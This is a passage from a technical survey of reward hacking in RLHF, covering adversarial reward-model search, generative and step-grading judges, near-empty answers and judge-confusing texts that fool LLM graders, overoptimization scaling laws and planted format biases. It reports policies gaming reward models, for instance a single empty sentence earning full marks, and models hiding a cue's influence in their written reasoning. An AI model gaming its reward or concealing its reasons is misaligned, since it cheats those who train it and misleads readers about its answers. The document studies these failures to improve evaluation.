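In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the protection depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. If they become rare fast enough, the error is light-tailed, and the best policy achieves high true quality as the penalty is relaxed. If they don't, the error is heavy-tailed, and some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which supports the objection, but they warn that future sources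 of reward may not be.

Retraining to correct the failures that Adv-RM finds delayed reward hacking considerably. This is the main evidence that policies do come near those failures, since otherwise correcting them should have made no difference to training. Another possible explanation is that any extra bad examples would have helped. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with a method that adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts. That method also helped, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM, so the search seems to contribute something beyond extra data.

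Tamber and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained policies against their protected reward models and against an ordinary one, using KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, and a language-model judge compared the results on 1,774 prompts. The judge preferred the policies from the protected reward models in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39 to 43%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the policies from the protected reward models won 52 to 54% of comparisons. These policies also stayed closer to their starting model. The protected reward models were no more accurate on ordinary preference tests, so better accuracy there can't explain the gain.

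These results show that training a reward model on strange failures can improve a policy even under a KL penalty, but they don't establish why. The policy might otherwise have written the same strange texts, or learning to ignore a random inserted sentence might have made the reward model's scores steadier on the ordinary responses that the policy does write.

### Disagreement as a standard of quality

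Adv-RM depends on the assumption that a response is probably bad if one reward model gives it a high score and another gives it a very low one. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the synthetic experiment by measuring the correlation between their two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward. The correlation was -0.05 on the starting model's ordinary answers, so disagreement carried almost no information about quality there. It was -0.70 on adversarial responses, where disagreement was much larger.

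They conclude that large disagreement is useful for finding failures, but that penalising every small disagreement during training may mostly add noise. The makers of URM-LLaMa-3-8B benefited from discarding uncertain pairs, which is compatible with this conclusion because they blamed unfamiliar responses for the trouble, and disagreement seems to be informative for such responses.

Agreement is a less reliable signal, because two reward models can share a mistake. Suppose that each score is the sum of true quality q, an error s that both models share, and an error of its own:

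R₁ = q + s + e₁

R₂ = q + s + e₂

The shared error cancels out of the difference R₁ - R₂. With λ = 10, the quantity that Adv-RM maximises becomes

R₁ - 10R₂ = e₁ - 10e₂ - 9(q + s)

The last term shows that the search avoids responses with a large shared error as strongly as it avoids good ones. If both reward models overrate length, the search will tend to write short responses and never reveal the problem. This may partly explain why it found missing punctuation and repeated prompts instead of flattery or padding. The term -10e₂ is a separate weakness, because it rewards responses that the second model scores too low. Human checks guard against such false alarms, and for the two Nemotron models the annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the supposed failures.

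Real reward models often share errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model overrates it. A search based on disagreement between reward models is therefore weakest on the surface cues for which there is the most evidence from human judgement.

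Comparing reward models' scores works better on a flaw that comes from one developer's data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model had learned to favor responses containing the word "AI". Given 1,000 pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time, whereas four outside reward models more often favored the version without it. Comparing scores would have exposed the problem quickly if the second model came from elsewhere. Two reward models trained on the same pairs in a different order, like those in the synthetic experiment, would probably both have learned to favor the word.

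## Judges that write out reasoning and models that grade reasoning steps

A generative reward model writes an evaluation before giving its verdict, whereas a scalar reward model gives only a score. Writing the evaluation first should make the model harder to fool, because it can use any errors it has identified, such as an answer confusing entanglement with superposition, when it chooses a verdict. This only helps if the verdict follows from the written reasons.

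### Two generative reward models

A generative reward model writes its evaluation one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so its comments on the two responses can influence its verdict. Developers often train such a model in two stages. It first imitates evaluations by a stronger model, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the verdict recorded in the preference data. In the second stage, the model can often earn the reward by choosing the longer response and making up reasons for the choice.

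Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, tried to prevent this. Their model, RightDiff, writes its evaluation in four parts:

- a list of differences between the responses, each marked as material or immaterial (length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them)
- a rubric, or list of criteria, based on the material differences
- a comparison of the responses on each criterion
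- a verdict

A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the evaluations for RightDiff to imitate. It wrote each rubric from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the full responses, which made it harder to invent criteria in support of a favourite. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for an evaluation was

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_align measures how well the differences and criteria match K reference points taken from the large model's evaluations. A small judge pairs each claim with at most one reference point and scores each match from 0 to 1, and R_align is the total divided by K. With four reference points and matches scored 1, 0.8 and 0, R_align is 1.8/4 = 0.45. The reward is then 0.45 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only the first K claims count, so listing dozens of differences doesn't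 raise the score.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, another approach to the problem by the same lead author. STEP-GRM also writes a rubric, judges each criterion and gives a verdict. During training, a separate model judges the responses on one criterion at a time, without seeing the other criteria or the verdict. If STEP-GRM correctly chooses response A and favours A on all five criteria, but the separate model agrees on only two, the evaluation gets full credit for the verdict and 0.4 for the criteria.

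Training also used reference rubrics, which STEP-GRM isn't given when it writes an evaluation. For each token of an evaluation, the researchers calculated the ratio of its probability with the reference rubric in the input to its probability without it. If Δ is the natural logarithm of that ratio, training reinforces the token with weight σ(5Δ). A token that the rubric makes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as probable gets 0.03.

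The table gives accuracy in percent for both models and for some of the evaluators that the two papers compare them with.

| Evaluator | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM, 8B | Generative | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RightDiff, 8B | Generative | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | Generative | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar | 90.4 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 93.8 | 67.3 |

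The scalar models did best on RewardBench and worst on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness. RightDiff led the Skywork model on RM-Bench by 21 points on Math, 10 on Code, 4 on Chat and less than 1 on Safety. Working through a calculation in writing helps a model find mistakes whatever the style of the answer, so much of the lead may come from better checking rather than from style having less influence.

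Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that RightDiff outperforms all open-source reward models. Their comparison omits the Skywork model in the table, but RightDiff still has a higher average on the two tests, 81.1 to 80.6. Neither paper's comparison includes the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Both teams also trained a version of their model with a reward for the verdict alone. The table below shows the results for RightDiff, and its last column gives the rate of correct verdicts whose stated reasons did not match the reference points.

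| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Imitation, then reward for the verdict | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Imitation, then the full RightDiff reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench and lowered it on RM-Bench. The changes are small, but they are what one would expect if the model had learned to rely more on style. The model also gave matching reasons less often.

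STEP-GRM showed a similar split on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons. Rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, a decline that tracking verdicts alone would have missed. The full method reached 76.7% on verdicts and 65.8% on criteria, so about a third of its judgements on criteria were still wrong.

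Language models helped prepare the reference reasons in both studies, and each full method rewarded something close to what these measures assess. The gains therefore show that the models learned to give better reasons by these measures, but not that the reasons determined the verdict.

The researchers also used their models to choose training pairs for a policy, which they tested on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Training with RightDiff raised the policy's win rate from 33.5% to 47.1%, or from 36.2% to 42.5% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment raised the score before training and lowered it afterwards, which suggests that the answers had become longer. It lowered the RightDiff policy's score by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a policy trained with a scalar Skywork model, although Chen, Huang and colleagues describe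 RightDiff as resisting length shortcuts. The RightDiff policy still had the highest adjusted score in their comparison.

### Comparing two answers at once

Earlier work also found a mismatch between judges' reasons and their verdicts. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared pairwise judging, in which the judge sees both responses and picks one, with pointwise judging, in which it scores each response separately and the higher score wins. The table gives accuracy in percent on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench.

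| Judge | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise | LLMBar, pairwise with explanation | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

All four judges did worse on the adversarial pairs when they saw both responses together. Jeong and colleagues suggest that judges comparing responses directly favour whatever is easiest to compare, as an interviewer might choose the more fluent of two candidates over the more skilled. The difference was 16 points for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 2 for GPT-4o, so the effect may matter little for current models.

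Pairwise judging was better on MT-Bench, but the comparison is not quite fair to pointwise judging. On LLMBar, the researchers calculated fine-grained pointwise scores from the judge's probabilities for each possible score. On MT-Bench, they used the raw scores, which tie more often, and a tie counts as an error when people had a preference.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered the accuracy of all four judges on LLMBar, as it had for GPT-4 in the original tests. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the weakness of the response it then chose. Their published example is less convincing, because many readers would agree with the choice that the dataset marks as an error. The task was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence, and the judge chose "Spinach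 It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" over a headline that never states the finding.

The researchers' remedy, PrePair, has the judge comment on each response separately, then use those comments to compare the two. It raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. When the judge saw both responses while writing the same kind of comments, it scored only 37.6%, so most of the benefit came from the separation. GPT-4o scored 86.2% with both versions, barely above its score with plain pairwise judging.

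### Answers with almost nothing in them

A judge that can find a subtle flaw may still accept an answer with no content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested fixed texts, submitting each one as the answer to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. Another text was designed to confuse the judge about which parts of its input were instructions and which were answers. It had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified result for a real model was 57.5%. The judge was no longer comparing the real answers, so this isn't a surface cue in the usual sense.

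Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure while training a policy. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had the correct answer to each question and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase announcing a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

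The team then tested several judges with ten near-empty responses, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On a set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%. The rate was 10.4% for GPT-4o, 0.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.7% for Claude 4. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse.

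Leaving the question out of the judge's input helped considerably. Perhaps a judge that sees the question works out the answer itself, finds that its answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without checking it.

Retraining was more effective. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 worked solutions to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty responses on the general questions, even though none of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. On another set of questions, the larger retrained judge still accepted about 5% of responses consisting of a single punctuation mark. The smaller retrained judge agreed closely with human judgements of ordinary answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it had not simply learned to reject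 more.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, still lists this weakness and gives acceptance rates as high as 80 to 90% for a group of models including o1 and Claude 4. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests on general questions, those two models accepted each near-empty response at most about 4% of the time. The problem seems to vary greatly between judges, and retraining can remove most of it.

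### Hiding the reason for an answer

An evaluator that reads a response's reasoning may also reward an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models give such accounts, using exam questions that contained a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They selected cases in which the cue changed a model's answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

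In one example, the question is which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model gives the correct answer, Mississippian, until the professor's opinion points to Hohokam. One response acknowledges that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor. Another falsely claims that the Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor.

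Chua and Evans collected pairs of this kind, in which both responses gave the same final answer to the same question. They had no access to the reward models that developers use in training, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for following instructions. Excluding ties, the response that hid the cue's influence scored higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which of three models wrote them. In the example about the temple-mound builders, the honest response scored 0 and the misleading one scored 9.

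This isn't a preference for a surface cue such as length or formatting, because the two responses give different information. The honest response tells readers that the answer rests on someone else's opinion, so they can discount it, while the other gives an apparently independent argument that did not produce the answer. A reward based only on the final answer would treat the two responses alike, whereas GPT-4o's ratings would encourage a policy to hide its reasons.

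Some of GPT-4o's ratings may still have been defensible. It saw each response alone, so it couldn't determine whether the cue had changed the answer. A model that admits to ignoring its own analysis also shows poor reasoning, which a rater could fairly mark down. For some cues, the model's prompt included an instruction not to be biased, but the preference remained strong for cues without one.

Length may also contribute. Chua and Evans found that the shorter response in each pair was the misleading one 69 to 82% of the time. A preference for brief, tidy reasoning could therefore favour misleading accounts even without a preference for concealment.

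### Grading each step

Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they should be more likely to catch a mistake in an answer that looks good. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such models for mathematics: two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score of the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step.

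They began by altering existing solutions and measuring the change in score, which can range from -1 to 1. Some edits changed only the style, and others damaged the logic or made the solution fit the question less well. The table gives the average changes for the two larger models.

| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | -0.01 | -0.02 |
| More words | -0.01 | -0.03 |
| Fewer words | -0.01 | -0.04 |
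| Reordering within a step | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | -0.85 | -0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to a step | -0.78 | -0.15 |
| Question removed | -0.07 | -0.20 |

Restyling changed the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Damaging the logic had much less consistent effects. Qwen's model usually penalised an unsupported assumption heavily, but in many cases the score hardly moved. Skywork's average penalty was small. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, neither model lowered its score consistently. The paper describes Skywork as better at detecting the mismatch, but the averages it reports fell more for Qwen (-0.32) than for Skywork (-0.20).

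Some of the small penalties may be reasonable. In the published example of an unsupported assumption, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues with the original calculation. If the calculation is still correct, a model that estimates the chance of success should lower its score only slightly.

The next test searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and looked for a single sequence of tokens, e, that maximised

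average score with e added - λ × Ω(e)

Here Ω is the uncertainty about which token belongs in each position. The search starts with blends of many tokens, and as λ increases, each blend gradually becomes one real token. The table shows how 100 such tokens affected the average score of eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions that the search had not used.

| Process reward model | Without added tokens | With added tokens |
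|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model was easy to fool, often with connecting words such as "therefore". The search barely affected the larger Skywork model and failed completely against Qwen's model.

### Training against the step scores

For the last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the reward. The algorithm samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the paper's summary, policies scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The two runs went wrong in different ways:

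- With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one problem in thirty. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions.
- With Qwen's model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

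A policy this small could probably solve few AIME problems under any reward, so its low accuracy alone is weak evidence. The large rise in scores without a matching rise in accuracy is stronger evidence. A stronger policy might have found correct solutions that also scored well.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain was due to style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

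(0.641 - 0.472) / (0.641 - 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but correct reasoning can't explain it, since the policy still solved almost nothing during training. This share may come from features of the content that make a solution look promising, such as the choice of method.

### Why passing the style test did not protect these models

A program that gave every solution a score of 0.9 would pass the style test perfectly, because its score would never change. A useful grader must also lower its score when the reasoning fails, and both models did this unevenly. The plain-language summary of *Reward Under Attack* for ICML 2026 compares current graders to fluency detectors. That description fits the Skywork results better than the Qwen ones, since a single empty sentence shows little fluency.

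Qwen's model is the clearest case because it went through all three tests. It ignored restyling and resisted the optimised tokens, yet it gave full marks to a solution with no mathematics in it. The use of the lowest step score explains how this could happen. For any additional step,

min(r₁, …, rₙ, rₙ₊₁) ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Adding a step can therefore never raise a solution's score if the scores of the earlier steps stay the same. A real attempt at a hard problem risks an error at every step, while a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mathematical error. The optimised tokens could not expose this weakness because the researchers added them to solutions that still contained their faulty steps, whereas during training the policy could leave out the solution altogether.

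The Skywork results point to another limit of the style test, which used ordinary solutions rather than ones from a policy trained for a high score. Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by 0.02 on average and the trained policy's scores by 0.17. The two figures come from different sizes of the Skywork model, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a reward model can be insensitive to the style of ordinary solutions but sensitive to the style that a policy develops in training.

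## What a policy learns from a reward model with a flaw

A pairwise test measures how often a reward model ranks the worse of two responses higher. The effect of such an error on a trained policy also depends on the size of the score gap, the weight of the KL penalty and how often the starting model writes the overrated response.

### From a score gap to a change in behaviour

For a prompt x, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

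sum over y of π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) - β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the first expression gives

β log Z - β × KL(π, π\*)

The last term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π\*) over responses sampled from π. It is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so π\* is the best policy. The formula for π\* is the same e^(r/β) rule as in the Schrödinger's cat example. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this rule to approximate a trained policy by reweighting responses from the starting model.

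Suppose that a reward model adds 0.300 to the score for a correct answer and 0.405 for a surface cue, which is the gap it would learn if annotators chose the response with the cue 60% of the time. A correct plain answer then scores 0.300, and a wrong answer with the cue scores 0.405. If the starting model writes only these two answers, equally often, the odds of the wrong one after training are

e^((0.405 - 0.300)/β) = e^(0.105/β)

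With β = 0.1, the odds of a wrong answer are 2.86 to 1, so the policy gives one 74% of the time. With β = 0.02, the odds are about 191 to 1, and the policy gives the wrong answer 99.5% of the time. In both cases, the reward model's flaw appears as one error on a pairwise test.

The KL penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. If a policy starts out evenly split between a right and a wrong answer and ends up always giving the wrong one, its KL divergence from the starting policy is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

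The outcome is much better if the policy can combine the cue with a correct answer, as with the padded sentence about the cat. Suppose the starting model writes all four combinations equally often: right or wrong, with or without the cue. With β = 0.1, the trained policy uses the cue in 98% of its answers, but 95% of its answers are correct, up from 50%. The first example applies when the cue and correctness conflict, for instance when an answer can sound certain only by leaving out a necessary caveat. They conflicted completely in the training run where a process reward model gave the maximum score to a single empty sentence, since no correct solution is empty.

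In best-of-n sampling, n determines how strongly the score affects the result. Suppose that 5% of the starting model's responses contain a cue so valuable that any response with it outscores every response without it. The chance that the selected response has the cue is

1 - 0.95^n

This is 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. As in the synthetic experiment with Adv-RM, the gold reward came from a reward model, here the six-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored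 the results with the gold reward model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(a - b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a - b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline. Setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak:

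best-of-n: d = a / (2b)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(a/b - 1)

The gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n (four times the KL divergence at the peak) and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning (7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak).

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n - (n - 1)/n, which grows slowly. If the gold reward peaked at n = 150, or about 4 nats, the curve would return to its starting level at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples per prompt. This is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested the curve's formula only up to n = 60,000, but it suggests that too large an n would mostly waste computing time. Reinforcement learning can pass the peak more easily, because without a KL penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

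Gold reward declined less when the proxy was larger. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, and more data helped beyond that point. The size of the policy had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. However, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was similar. This is weak evidence about current policies, because the comparison covers only two sizes of an old model. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

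A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The average quality of responses with a score of s is then

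s × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

This always rises with s, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

The gold reward model is also an imperfect standard. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected "A sponge" with n = 10 and a sentence about water getting into potholes with n = 30,000. The gold reward model gave the longer, wrong answer a score of 0.55 and the right one 0.48. Like Adv-RM, the experiment can therefore miss reward hacking that exploits errors the two reward models share.

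### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's comparisons in place of the gold reward, it found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. Smaller models and models that stayed closer to their starting point relied more on length.

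Aouad and colleagues looked for a simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192.

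They also derived a limit on the gain from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The gain over the starting model is at most

s √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the logarithm by at most 0.69, so it justifies only slightly more optimisation.

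A curve based on √(log M) fitted the measured peaks well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy (1 would be a perfect fit). A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 0.990, but one based on √M reached only 0.803. The results for the smallest proxy show that the benefit of more data shrinks quickly, but they don't determine the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

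Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The labels in their main experiments followed the gold reward exactly, so the curve doesn't reflect the effect of biases in human labels, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

### The share of the reward that came from length

The curves don't show what a policy changes to get a higher score. *A Long Way to Go* examined length. It trained policies based on Llama 7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which has votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which has automatically generated preferences about dialogue.

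The paper sorted responses written before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. The average within a band would rise if the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, but not if it had only learned to write longer ones, which would fall in higher bands.

| Data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Total reward gain | Share of gain within length bands |
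|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain was associated with longer answers. But few WebGPT or Stack responses from before and after training had similar lengths, which makes the comparison within length bands less reliable. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty kept the WebGPT answers much shorter and raised the share of the gain within length bands to 15.1%, which is still small. The Stack answers started close to the maximum length, so the policy had less to gain by lengthening them.

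The bands also can't separate padding from information, since adding relevant facts would move an answer to a higher band too.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone:

1 - | length/L - 1 |

The target length L was 156, 120 or 250 tokens, depending on the data. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. The table gives the policies' win rates and the result of drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

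| Data | Learned reward model | Length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better than a formula that did not use the answers' content, except on WebGPT, where they led by two points. This is stronger evidence than the length bands provide, because the researchers controlled the reward.

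The simulated annotators may have responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length wrote answers averaging 118 tokens, about half as long as those of the policy trained with the reward model. It also beat the longest-of-eight method, whose answers averaged 141 tokens, so training for length must have changed something besides length. The paper suggests that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT was 53%. These were small models from 2023, and stronger reward models may improve more on training for length alone.

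### Planting a preference for bold type or lists

Deliberately adding a flaw to a reward model, while keeping everything else the same, can show whether the flaw causes a habit in the policy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this with bold type and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed examples containing these formats from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in format, with the formatted response always the chosen one.

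Reward models were trained on the mixtures and tested on 200 new pairs per format. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted response higher in about half of the pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each result comes from a reward model with only one kind of pair added. At 0.70%, a few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference. These pairs are unusually effective because their responses differ only in format, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the format. The formatted response is always chosen, so the best-fitting gap between the rewards is ln(1/0), which is infinite, and only the limited amount of training keeps the gap small. Ordinary preference data would teach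 the preference less efficiently because the responses also differ in other ways and some labels favor the unformatted one.

The next experiment used DPO to train policies from Llama-3-8B-it, a chatbot that already used a lot of bold type and lists. Each reward model ranked five of the chatbot's answers to each prompt, and the policy learned from the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. All the policies used more of both formats after training, including the one trained with the reward model that had no added pairs. The reward model with the planted preference for bold produced a larger increase in bold type. Since the starting policy and the prompts were the same, the planted preference is the likely cause of the extra increase. The rest of the increase must have another cause, perhaps the leftover preference for bold (57.5%) or a link between formatting and better content in the chatbot's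 answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared training on one batch of responses with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses for each of three rounds. Iterative DPO used the same total number of prompts but increased the use of both formats much more, as did PPO, which also trains on fresh responses. The researchers attribute the difference to continued exploration, which lets a policy find and repeat whatever the reward model overrates.

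The KL penalty may be part of the explanation for iterative DPO. After each round, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model from which the penalty measures distance with the latest policy. If every round reached its optimum, the starting probability of a response would be multiplied by e^(r/β) each time, giving after k rounds

π₀(y|x) e^(k r(x, y)/β)

Three rounds would then have the same effect as dividing β by three. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the share of wrong answers would rise from 74% to 96%. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in each round, but moving the reference point would still weaken the penalty.

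Collecting new human labels between rounds might have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrained the reward model in each of k rounds, the gold reward at distance d would be higher by b × d × log k than with a single reward model. They assume that each new reward model is as good as the first, and they did not test the calculation. In the experiment on bold type and lists, the reward model stayed the same throughout, so the policy could exploit the same flaw in every round.

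That experiment measured success by the share of responses that contained the format. The result shows that a preference planted in a few hundred pairs can reach the policy through the reward model, but it doesn't show that the policy's answers became less accurate.

### Similar reward models, different policies

Training on mathematics makes accuracy easy to check. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of reward model, including their own design, CausalRM, on the same preferences, then used PPO to train a policy against each. The table gives averages over GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems.

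| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Policy's accuracy on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM's pairwise accuracy was less than 2 points below the standard reward model's, but the policy trained with it ended up 20 points less accurate. During training, the score InfoRM gave the policy diverged sharply from the policy's accuracy.

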